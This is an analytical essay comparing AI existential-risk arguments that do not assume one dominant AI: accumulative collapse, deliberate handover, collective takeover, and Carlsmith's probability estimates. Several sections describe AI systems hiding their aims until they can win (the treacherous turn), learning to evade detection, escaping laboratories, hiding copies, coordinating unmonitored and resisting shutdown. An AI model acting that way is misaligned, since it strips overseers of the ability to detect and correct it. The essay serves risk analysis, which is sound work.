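Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace people in almost every role, even if it could never defeat them. Two other arguments assume less. In the first, many AI systems of limited ability together do enough damage for society to collapse. In the second, people deliberately put AI in charge, so it doesn't have to take control from them. Neither argument requires AI to be stronger than humanity at the start, but both are incomplete without a reason why people could not recover afterwards.

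### Damage that builds up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasted two hypotheses. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the existential risk is that superintelligence could cause abrupt, large-scale events that kill everyone or permanently reduce what humanity can achieve. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

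Kasirzadeh uses "decisive" in a different sense from Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad in total. The accumulative hypothesis also ends with a sudden event, so the two hypotheses differ mainly in what leads up to it. In the decisive case, one superintelligence reaches into every part of society, while in the accumulative case, many AI systems each disturb some part of it and the disturbances reinforce one another. She compares this to climate change, where each emission is tiny but their combined effect may be irreversible.

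Her hypothesis also bears on a dispute among AI researchers. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about existential risk, said his worries were different from Timnit Gebru's concerns about the ethics of AI, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms Gebru is concerned about could help cause an existential catastrophe.

To describe how harms could add up, she used *systems analysis*, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. It divides the process into four stages:

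1. *Perturbation.* Something goes wrong in one place, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. *Propagation.* The effect travels along existing connections. A small trading error, for example, can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets.
3. *Cascade.* The effect grows as it spreads. Other AI systems may build on a faulty output and make the error worse, or the disturbance may return to where it started and go round again.
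4. *Transition.* Past some threshold, one more small disturbance changes the whole system, much as a glass under rising pressure suddenly shatters.

Kasirzadeh applied these stages to the economy, politics and the military. In one example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Each round of this cycle weakens democratic institutions.

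Damage accumulates only if it comes faster than people can repair it. For example, a society that loses 5 points of resilience a year and regains 4 would fall from 100 points to 50 in 50 years. If it regained 6, no damage would build up. Kasirzadeh expects the capacity for repair to shrink as the damage grows, but she did not estimate either rate or say where the thresholds lie. She proposed computer simulations to study this, and a network of bodies that would watch different sectors and share warnings, as financial regulators do.

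### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040 in this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. AI systems maintain themselves, so few new jobs appear, and companies block the taxes that would pay for a basic income. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Rival blocs led by the United States and China run separate financial systems. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to design deadlier pathogens, and criminals have hijacked household devices, including mirrors and refrigerators, to attack power grids.

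Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose power, markets crash and riots follow. Citizens who have learned to distrust everything they read do not cooperate with efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks fail in the unfamiliar conditions. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

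Much of this could happen without AI. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and propaganda and surveillance are much older than that. AI mostly adds scale. It lets propagandists address each person individually, and it lets people without much training attempt what used to require experts. The loss of 40% of jobs assumes much more capable AI than the rest of the scenario does, but Kasirzadeh does not say whether the collapse would still happen without that loss.

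AI could be responsible for most of the risk even if it had nothing to do with the trigger. Suppose society can normally withstand anything short of a once-in-a-thousand-years shock. The chance of such a shock in the next 30 years is about 3%. If AI weakens society so much that a once-in-fifty-years shock would overwhelm it, the chance of an overwhelming shock in that period rises to about 45%, whether the shock is a cyberattack or a solar storm.

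However, people also use AI to make society more resilient, so what matters is the net effect. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball (2026) describes how frontier AI systems found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure in October 2026, and how people disclosed them as part of an urgent effort to strengthen the world's software. MISTER includes hardly any such repairs. It explains coherently how several harms could combine, but gives little reason to expect that the harms would outpace the repairs.

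### Would people recover?

Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replied that the modern world is much more connected, and pointed to Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere.

This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and was above its 2019 level a year later. A far worse collapse, with no unaffected region to send help, would take longer to recover from, but the survivors would still have books, tools and much knowledge that people in earlier collapses lacked.

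A hostile AI that had won a war against humanity could prevent a recovery. In the MISTER scenario, nobody is trying to prevent one, and the AI systems depend on the same grids that have failed. The scenario does include engineered pathogens and large wars, either of which might kill too many people for the survivors to recover. In that case, weapons would cause the permanent damage, and the accumulated harms would be the reason governments failed to prevent their use. The accumulated harms would still add to the risk, but the ending would be much more like the abrupt catastrophes in the accounts that Kasirzadeh wanted to supplement.

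She says the scenario could end in irreversible collapse, but she also offers a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential. The weaker version is easier to defend. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one, but there is at least one reason, which is that the usual decisive scenario includes an agent that would stop people from rebuilding.

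The argument still makes a modest assumption about AI's capabilities. AI has to be cheap, widely used and good at certain tasks, such as finding software flaws or imitating people. No AI has to surpass people in general or have its own aims, and all AI systems together could still be weaker than humanity.

### Putting AI in charge on purpose

In a deliberate *handover*, people intend AI to take over important decisions, whereas in gradual disempowerment nobody chooses the overall result. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reported that during her first three weeks in San Francisco, a man building AI at a large company told her humanity would end up permanently disempowered under an AI that he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he was more afraid that everyone would die.

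Teslo distinguishes *handoverism*, in which humanity survives but AI directs its future, from *successionism*, which holds that human extinction would be acceptable or even good if something better replaced us. She quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main one. Teslo thinks few people are successionists, but she found handoverism alarmingly common, including among people who work to prevent extinction. As an example, she cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that he would rather let a godlike and fully aligned AI choose its own direction for humanity.

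These impressions come from conversations and essays, so they show that some people hold such views but not how many. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the AI companies.

Company leaders reject the idea in public. In November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity should let superintelligent AI make some of its decisions. Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and that he had consistently written that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI (reply in Lovely, 2026, *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*). Williams and Lovely were not convinced. Lovely pointed to an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, about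 a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements and doubted that the company had fully approved the slide.

Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI but giving his own views, also opposes handover. In a lecture at Harvard, he called it the industry's "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people accept it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

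So people might hand over power for quite different reasons, and each reason requires something different of AI:

| Reason for handing over | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI would govern better | People believe this, rightly or wrongly |
| Rivals are handing over | AI gives its users a real advantage |
| AI deserves to succeed us | People believe that AI minds matter at least as much as human ones |

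In two of these cases, people might hand over control just because they believe the AI is competent. Kings have taken advice from astrologers who could predict nothing. But people would probably notice if an incompetent AI governed them, and would try to remove it. A lasting handover therefore requires an AI that can keep society running reasonably well, or one that people can no longer remove.

### A defence of handover

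In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued that the best future is one in which AI makes most high-stakes decisions. Developers can train AI to be compassionate and honest, whereas people evolved without any such aim. AI could also be more intelligent than people, and fast enough to manage dangers that develop too quickly for human decisions. It should keep revising its moral views, because almost every past society has made terrible moral errors and ours is probably no exception.

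The blogger compares three futures. In the best, AI discovers the correct values and pursues them. If there are no correct values, AI could instead pursue a compromise among the moral views people would hold after careful reflection. In the third, people stay in charge and nobody directs resources towards any considered set of values. The blogger guesses that the compromise has less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that the human-run future has less than 10% of the value of the compromise. By these guesses, if there are correct values, keeping people in charge would lose more than 99% of the future's potential value.

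These figures are guesses, and they rely heavily on the claims that most future minds will be digital and that people would neglect or abuse them. Most of the argument also depends on digital minds having experiences, because otherwise their numbers would not matter. If they did have experiences, permanent human rule could be a catastrophe for billions of times more beings than it benefited. A person's view of handover may therefore depend more on whether they think AI could be conscious than on how well they think it could govern.

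Bentham's Bulldog opposes a handover until people have strong evidence that the AI is not scheming and have seen it make good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company. The AI would also need to have more coherent preferences than current systems and be good at philosophy, which people could check by asking professional philosophers whether it reasons better than the best of them.

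That last check is hard to rely on. If a superintelligent AI recommended something that nearly everyone found repugnant, it might have discovered a truth that people had missed, or made a mistake too subtle for them to find. The philosophers could recognise good arguments they could follow, but the case for handover is strongest for decisions where the arguments are too difficult for them to follow.

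The blogger Bentham's Bulldog compares handover to electing representatives, who also decide on other people's behalf. But voters can dismiss their representatives. The blogger does insist on "no lock-in", meaning that the AI must be willing to change its values when it finds good reasons, but this would not give people any power to replace it.

One proposed way people could hand over control is by giving AI systems political rights. If 8 billion people shared an electorate with 72 billion AI voters, people would have 10% of the votes and could not reverse the decision without AI support. Anyone with enough computers could also create more voters by running more copies of an AI.

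Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which people could keep the solar system while AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so both sides might get nearly everything they want. But the deal would be hard to enforce. In Shakespeare's King Lear, the king gives his kingdom to two of his daughters on condition that he keeps a hundred knights. The daughters reduce this to fifty, then to twenty-five, and then ask why he needs even one. They could not have taken the kingdom by force, but once he has given it to them, he has no way to make them keep the bargain.

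### Delegation that people can and cannot undo

Whether people could undo a handover matters more than how many decisions it covers. By Martin McKee's definition in *Who Can Say No?* (2026), people control a system only if one of them can notice when something goes badly wrong, object to the decision, halt the system and undo what it did. That person must also have something to lose by failing to act. He thinks organisations give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody can refuse.

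People can freely delegate work to AI and still pass this test. A city might let AI time its traffic lights simply because the AI is useful. The city still has control if an engineer reads the accident reports, can return to the old timetable, and would lose their job for ignoring a series of crashes. Governments could delegate much of their work this way without endangering anyone's control.

Competition puts those who refuse to hand control to AI at a disadvantage, including company boards that would rather keep overseeing their AI. The boards could all restore oversight together if a regulator required it, so the person who can stop the system has to be outside the company. Competing countries have no such regulator, and the only equivalent is a treaty.

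Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* applies this reasoning to AI development itself. As AI systems improve, a developer must defer to them on more and more decisions to stay competitive. One main approach to handling AI risk is therefore to let AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors and deciding on strategy. Redwood Research thinks this is safest with systems only slightly more capable than the task requires. The systems also have to be trustworthy, but a developer in a race may have to defer before it knows whether they are.

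Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, apart from not building superintelligent AI at all. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control by monitoring AI systems and ensuring aligned ones stay ahead of misaligned ones. Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present path, and his plan would need a limit on the speed of progress that he does not know how to set. Ball also conceded he might be wrong about keeping people in charge. If companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete human ones, he said, people might have to give up many basic principles of liberalism.

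The argument from competitive pressure depends on AI making better or faster decisions than people, by enough that those who refuse to use it lose to competitors who do, but the AI does not have to be able to overpower anyone.

An irreversible transfer is different because people can no longer stop the system. Suppose a government lets AI choose its policies but keeps human soldiers, police and power-station staff. The government could still withdraw the AI's authority, even if it rarely questions the AI's choices. If it also lets AI run the army and the power stations, it could withdraw that authority only with the AI's cooperation. An AI that could never have seized power might therefore become impossible to remove because people gave it control, so this danger doesn't require AI that could overpower people before the handover.

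### When would consent be enough?

Consent affects whether a handover of power to AI wrongs the people who lose power, but a handover that everyone consents to can still be a catastrophe. If everyone freely chose an AI that then spent the galaxy's resources on worthless projects, humanity would lose as much as if the AI had seized power and done the same. Consent prevents a catastrophe only if people are right about what they are choosing, or can reverse the choice if they are wrong.

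It is also unclear whether people could consent freely. The man Teslo spoke to preferred handover to extinction. A patient can validly consent to a dangerous operation to avoid death, but the surgeon did not cause the disease. AI companies are building the systems that make extinction possible, so they cannot treat people's preference for being ruled rather than killed as approval of the whole project. To consent freely, people would also need the option of a future without superintelligence.

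Teslo asks where most of humanity would have a say. Williams reports that handover is extremely unpopular with the public. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) complains that effective altruism, an influential movement in AI safety, is too close to AI companies and too open to giving the future to AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly set the pace of AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and governments. A similar assembly could consider a handover.

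Even if 99% of 8 billion people agreed to an irreversible transfer of power, 80 million would not have. In an ordinary vote, the losing side accepts the result partly because it can try again. After an irreversible transfer it never could, so a majority large enough to justify delegating power may not justify giving it up forever.

Future people cannot vote on decisions made today. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that no generation has the right to bind the next, and calculated from mortality tables that every law should expire after 19 years. Bentham's Bulldog would answer that values will drift whatever we do, and that keeping humans in charge also imposes a choice on future minds, most of them digital. This is true, but keeping control lets later generations decide whether to hand it over, and an irreversible handover would not.

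### Could later generations take control back?

People have sometimes recovered power after a very long time. Military rulers governed Japan for most of the period from the late twelfth century until 1868, when regional lords' forces defeated the last shogun and restored imperial rule. The lords had their own soldiers and weapons, and the leaders of their forces had experience of governing, but people who had lived under AI for several generations might have neither.

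People can lose skills by delegating work to AI, even when everyone is pleased with the results. Jack Despain Zhou's *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) describes a friend who had never run Pokémon Blue but had a new world record after a couple of days of having Claude optimise a computer-assisted speedrun. A society that set its energy policy this way for fifty years might get excellent policies throughout but end up with nobody able to write one.

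People's chance of regaining control depends heavily on how quickly these abilities fade. If each generation had a 20% chance of taking control back, the chance that at least one of the next ten would succeed would be about 89%. If the chance started at 20% but halved with every generation, people would have only about a 35% chance of ever succeeding. More than half of that 35% would come from the first generation after a handover, which would probably have the least reason to want control back.

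An aligned AI might return power if people asked for it, and it could help them relearn what they had forgotten, but their control would then depend on the AI's continued goodwill. There would be better evidence that people have control if somebody had used or tested the means of stopping the system, as McKee requires. For instance, a country could run its power grid without AI for one day every year. Each exercise would cost money that a competitor could save by skipping it.

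## What else must be true once the single dominant AI is dropped?

Someone who doubts that one AI will dominate the world cannot keep the rest of Bostrom's argument unchanged, because the main reason for that claim also supported other parts of the argument. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three features of the case in *Superintelligence*: Bostrom located the danger in misaligned AI, expected a discontinuity, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely. Later writers had dropped one or more of these features, and generally argued in less detail than Bostrom.

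### Three claims that depended on a sudden jump

According to Adamczewski, the discontinuity supported three separate claims:

- One AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage. A sudden jump may carry one project past everybody else before they can catch up.
- People could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error. If AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in one step, the first serious failure is also the last.
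- A misaligned AI could hide its aims until it was able to win. Bostrom called the moment when it stops pretending the *treacherous turn*. A jump makes this easier because there is no long period in which AI systems are clever enough to try to deceive people but too clumsy to succeed.

The jump does not strictly entail any of these three claims. Several projects might make it at the same moment, and then none would have a decisive strategic advantage, although people would still have little time to learn. One project might also pull ahead without a jump, as Kokotajlo thought possible for a corporation that did 30% of the relevant research. Rejecting the jump therefore does not show that the claims are false, but it removes the main support for each, and anyone who still relies on one needs a new argument for it.

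Adamczewski cites Paul Christiano and Katja Grace as people who dropped the assumption of a discontinuity but still saw misaligned AI as the danger. Their version of the argument requires AI systems to have an advantage over people, but not over one another. That requirement is easier to satisfy, but if AI systems improve gradually, why don't people notice the misalignment and fix it while the systems are still weak?

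Adamczewski also discussed arguments that don't involve misalignment, such as that people could misuse AI or that AI could make war between great powers more likely. These arguments don't depend on a jump either, so they require fewer assumptions than Bostrom's, but Adamczewski thought the harm would rarely be existential.

### Which AI systems would have to be able to win?

Without a dominant AI, a takeover argument needs some other account of how AI systems could defeat people. Joseph Carlsmith's essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes four situations in which they could:

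- *Unilateral*: one AI could take over without help from any other.
- *Coordinated*: a group of AIs could take over by acting jointly, and is able to act jointly.
- *Short-term correlated*: a group would disempower nearly everyone if all its members sought power within a short period, even without coordinating.
- *Long-term correlated*: the same is true even if they sought power at different times over a long period.

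He calls all four "decisive strategic advantages", but only the unilateral case fits Bostrom's use of the term. It is also the only case in which a single AI's choice is enough for disaster. In the others, every member of the group has to seek power.

A long-term correlated advantage requires more powerful AI, or weaker human defences, than a short-term one. A group of AIs that could win with its attempts spread over years could presumably also win if it made them all within a week, when people would have less time to respond. The reverse does not hold, because if one AI escapes from a laboratory and another escapes six months later, people may have dealt with the first by the time the second gets going.

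The essay also argues that preventing a unilateral advantage tends to create a coordinated one. People might need a superintelligent AI to defend their networks against a superintelligent hacker, or an AI to supervise another AI whose behaviour they can't understand. If only other powerful AIs are holding the strongest AI back, all of them together could probably defeat everybody else. So a critic who tells Bostrom that other AIs would stop a dominant one may be conceding that AIs would be collectively capable of a takeover.

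The essay acknowledges that this doesn't necessarily follow. People could get some of their protection from software that has no goals, from technology that favours the defender, or from their own work. AIs might also be unable to coordinate if they can't communicate unmonitored, even if they would win by coordinating. But cutting off communication would not prevent a correlated failure of the kind Christiano described, and one AI's visible attempt to take control could prompt others to join in.

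Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, list three reasons AI systems might succeed in gaining power: they might be far more capable than people, there might be very many of them, or people might give them power because they are useful. Each reason needs a different further premise. A far more capable AI might need no allies. Large numbers help only if the systems cooperate or fail together. Power that people have given away is dangerous only if they cannot take it back when something goes wrong.

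### Would slower change give people enough warning?

If AI improves gradually, people should see smaller failures before a fatal one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, quotes a version of this objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued that people should notice a real problem well before it became catastrophic, and would presumably stop building systems that kept failing in horrible and confusing ways.

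Carlsmith agreed that there would probably be *warning shots*, in which people catch a fairly weak AI lying to them, breaking out of a contained environment or taking resources without permission. Researchers might even provoke such behaviour in conditions they were confident they could control. He thought warning shots would be important evidence that alignment methods were not working, but gave three reasons not to rely on them.

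One condition is that noticing a problem isn't enough to solve it. Developers who penalise an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect, without changing its aims.

Warnings may also become rarer as AI systems become more capable, whether or not they become safer, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power people would detect. If incidents fall from fifty a year to five, developers may have improved the systems' aims, or the systems may have become better at hiding them. An AI may even learn that power is useful at the same time as it learns that getting caught would set it back. In that case, the period of clumsy attempts could be short even if AI in general improves slowly. Something like the treacherous turn could therefore happen without a sudden jump in capability.

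Finally, some people may press on despite the warnings, because they think the risk is lower or care more about profit and power. Carlsmith compared this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions continued. He acknowledged that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, and so harder to ignore.

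These reasons show only that warnings might not be enough. Carlsmith also gave examples of restraint. Accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and people have so far avoided cloning humans. After a serious AI incident, companies might recall products and governments might agree to bans that would have seemed impossible before.

How much a slower takeoff helps depends on why people fail to respond. Suppose there are five serious incidents before AI becomes too powerful to stop, and each has a 30% chance of prompting an adequate response. If the chances are independent, people have about an 83% chance of responding adequately to at least one. But if a single obstacle, such as rivalry between two countries, determines whether they respond to any of them, the chance stays at 30% however many incidents there are.

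The speed of change also has to be compared with the speed of the response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* contrasts the time between important changes in AI with the time people need to assess and adapt to each one. If developers release a new generation every six months and a regulator needs eighteen months to write rules for it, three more generations will have arrived by the time the rules do. So even a takeoff that lasts several years may be fast for a government, although people may still be protected if existing rules cover the new systems or the regulator delays their release.

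Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* also contrasts two possible paths. On one, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a rapid intelligence explosion. On the other, increasingly useful AI drives growth throughout the economy, and society learns to handle it through trial and error. Only the second gives people much practice with the kind of AI that might later threaten them.

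### Checkpoints before and after superintelligence

Critics of AI risk arguments often object that people can decide to avoid the danger. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful malevolent computer was "don't build one". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this objection as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to the argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints, and at each one they could choose differently. They would have to build it, let it control the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down.

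Swoboda and colleagues do not think checkpoints offer much protection once a superintelligence exists. It could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself in many places without anyone's help. They think the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build it, is more promising. But new abilities can appear unexpectedly, so people may not recognise a dangerous system in advance, and even if they do, they may not agree to stop. No leading AI laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in March 2023. That letter did not follow a disaster, though, so this is only modest evidence of how laboratories would respond to one.

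The reply about later checkpoints works only if AI is extremely capable. An AI that can break into any weapons system and survive any attempt at shutdown is close to Bostrom's dominant AI. Writers who assume only that AI systems are about as capable as people cannot use this reply. They need to explain instead why people would be unable or unwilling to switch the systems off, for example because hospitals and power grids depend on them.

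The warning signs would also differ between versions of the argument. Before a collective takeover, people might catch AI systems stealing money or deceiving their developers. Gradual disempowerment could happen without any AI doing anything wrong, so the main warning might be a falling human share of income and influence, which people could overlook while their living standards rise. But the change would be slow and economists could partly measure it, so people might have decades to act.

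In Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, people see most of the harms as they occur, so her hypothesis also requires that those harms weaken society's ability to respond. People can also see a deliberate handover of control as it happens, so they need warning about how the AI would use its power once they could no longer replace it.

### Five versions side by side

The table states what each version assumes about AI, what it has to add and what follows if everything in the row is true.

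| Version | Capability premise | Premises it must add | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dominant AI | One AI is more powerful than humanity and all other AIs combined | It is misaligned, it uses its advantage, and people do not discover its aims in time | One AI permanently controls the world, and people die or lose their power |
| Collective takeover | The AIs that seek power are together stronger than everyone who resists them | Misalignment is widespread, the AIs coordinate or fail at about the same time, and people do not fix the problem after earlier failures | Humanity permanently loses power to many AIs, and may or may not survive |
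| Gradual disempowerment | AI does almost every job better or more cheaply than people | Competition drives adoption, institutions serve people less when they no longer need them, and owners and voters fail to reverse this | People permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and states, whether they are rich or poor |
| Accumulative risk | Cheap and widely used AI is good at some harmful tasks | Harms build up faster than people repair them, a trigger causes collapse, and survivors cannot rebuild | Civilisation collapses permanently |
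| Deliberate handover | AI can keep society running, or people can no longer remove it | People choose to transfer power, they cannot reverse the choice, and the AI wastes most of what the future could have held | People permanently give up control, and the resulting future is far worse than one they could have had |

The single-AI premise implies that all AIs together are more powerful than humanity, but the reverse is false, as the earlier example of a thousand weak AI systems shows. Even so, the capability premises cannot all be ranked from strongest to weakest.

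An AI might be able to overpower people without being able to replace them at work. For example, an AI that designs pathogens might be bad at nursing. So the premise that a single AI could overpower people does not entail the premise of gradual disempowerment, that AI could replace them. AI could also replace people at work without being able to win a war, if people keep the military jobs. But if AI also takes over almost all the work of soldiers, police officers and power-station engineers, AI systems acting together will probably be able to overpower people.

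The accumulative premise is the easiest to satisfy, because in most worlds where AI can do nearly every job, cheap AI will also be good at some harmful tasks. But the single-AI premise does not entail it, since a secret project could produce a dominant AI before anyone else was using AI much.

The arguments also reach different conclusions. Extinction would end humanity's influence over the future, but people could also lose that influence and survive. After a permanent collapse, the survivors might govern themselves in small communities with no working computers, so AI would not necessarily be in charge. Evidence for one of these outcomes is therefore not necessarily evidence for another.

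Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adds that AI could gain a lot of power without disempowering people. A basketball coach, for example, has power over a team that has agreed to the arrangement and benefits from it. Bales uses *domination* for illegitimate power over people, *incapacitation* for the loss of their ability to build good lives, and *disenfranchisement* for humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. In the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are disenfranchised but not incapacitated, while in absolute disempowerment they are both. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

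### Rapid destruction or gradual control

Some arguments leave open whether AI would take over rapidly or gradually. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) summarised the usual argument as three claims: superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future. She wrote that the third claim requires at least one of two things to be true: superhuman AI would destroy humanity rapidly, or it would gradually gain control by accumulating power and resources.

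The claim of either rapid destruction or gradual control is harder to refute than either half alone, because showing that an intelligence explosion is impossible does not rule out gradual control. But a defender who gives up rapid destruction must then establish gradual control on its own, and Grace raised doubts about both halves.

Grace's argument against rapid destruction was that human power comes mostly from knowledge that people have shared and accumulated, not from individual intelligence. She compared Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the world. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took a huge workforce several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person would therefore probably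 not outdo a whole society. This is a good objection to the scenario of a lone AI that is only slightly superhuman, but Grace acknowledged that it does not rule out a large group of AIs achieving much more.

Grace questioned how AI systems would gradually accumulate power. Their owners might keep the income from their work. People would also have AI tools, so an independent AI might have only a small advantage over a person using them. Employers might choose workers they trusted over an AI whose aims they could not check. These obstacles could slow the process a lot, but she thought AI systems might still take power in the long run as they improved.

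In Grace's gradual route, AI systems have goals that conflict with people's and use their growing resources to pursue them. Gradual disempowerment does not require such goals, so it avoids objections to the claim that AI will have them. But anyone who argues that it is a risk has to show that institutions run by people would neglect people's interests.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report shows how an argument for AI risk can work without a dominant AI. He states that he does not assume a fast takeoff, or one that leaves a single actor far ahead. His argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true.

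| By 2070 … | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power over people would help it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that will not seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
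| Some systems in use do seek power this way, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth premise is about AI systems "in aggregate". Carlsmith pointed out that no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still powerless compared with humans. People could be similarly powerless against many competing AIs. Suppose, for illustration, that a single AI takes over in half of the futures that satisfy this premise. If Carlsmith had required a single winner, the premise would have had a probability of 20% and his total estimate would have been about 2.6%, half of what it is when both kinds of future count.

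The estimate already accounts for warning shots, which are one reason Carlsmith gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false. He also thought people might recover after the damage that premise describes, since $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Someone who trusts people to respond well to warnings should assign a lower probability to the fourth or fifth premise, and halving either probability halves the overall estimate.

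In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases in the probabilities of several premises can have this effect. For example, 75, 92, 46, 75, 46 and 95% multiply to about 10%. The low and high values he originally tried for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, so he advised readers not to put much weight on the exact figure.

One criticism is that multiplying the probabilities of many premises makes catastrophe look too unlikely. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asked which conditions lead to failure, when he could have asked which conditions lead to a safe state. Suppose safety requires that researchers solve alignment, all leading developers use the solution, and nobody steals a dangerous system. If each has an independent 80% chance, the chance of all three is only 51%. But missing one would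 not make catastrophe certain, so this framing can overstate the risk, just as Carlsmith's can understate it.

Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, and then in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and still put the risk at about 5%. He admitted that this did little to remove the possible bias, because he already had his original numbers in mind. He also recognised that AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises was false, and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that did not quite fit them.

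Carlsmith's 5% estimate leaves out cases where AI gives power to the wrong people and cases where misaligned AI causes a catastrophe without seeking power. It also excludes a deliberate choice to share power with AI, which he thought might eventually be right. The estimate therefore has little bearing on accumulative risk, a deliberate handover or gradual disempowerment without power-seeking.

### Why a likelier premise can support less

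The probabilities of the premises within one route to catastrophe multiply, while the probabilities of separate routes add if the routes cannot both happen. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that one AI becomes dominant, and that this leads to catastrophe half the time. Suppose also that there is a 0.4 probability of powerful AIs with none dominant. In that case they share a serious misalignment with probability 0.2, and if they do, catastrophe follows half the time:

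one dominant AI: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

many powerful AIs: 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04

total: 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09

Someone who stops expecting a single dominant AI removes that route's 0.05 from the total, leaving 0.04 for the route with many AIs. But the 0.04 depends on the added premise about shared misalignment. If that premise has a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.2, only 0.01 remains. If it has a probability of 0.5, the route with many AIs rises to 0.10, which is more than the original 0.09 for both routes combined.

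A weaker premise is more likely to be true because it holds in more possible futures. In the example, the probability that powerful AI exists, with or without a dominant system, is 0.5, five times the probability of a dominant AI. But many of the extra futures don't end in catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 50% given a dominant AI to 18% given powerful AI of any kind (0.09 ÷ 0.5).

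Adding a premise can restore the stronger support. If many powerful AIs share a misalignment, catastrophe again follows half the time. But the probability that there are powerful AIs with none dominant and that they share a misalignment is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, less than the 0.1 for a dominant AI. So an argument with a more modest capability premise may be no more likely to succeed overall.

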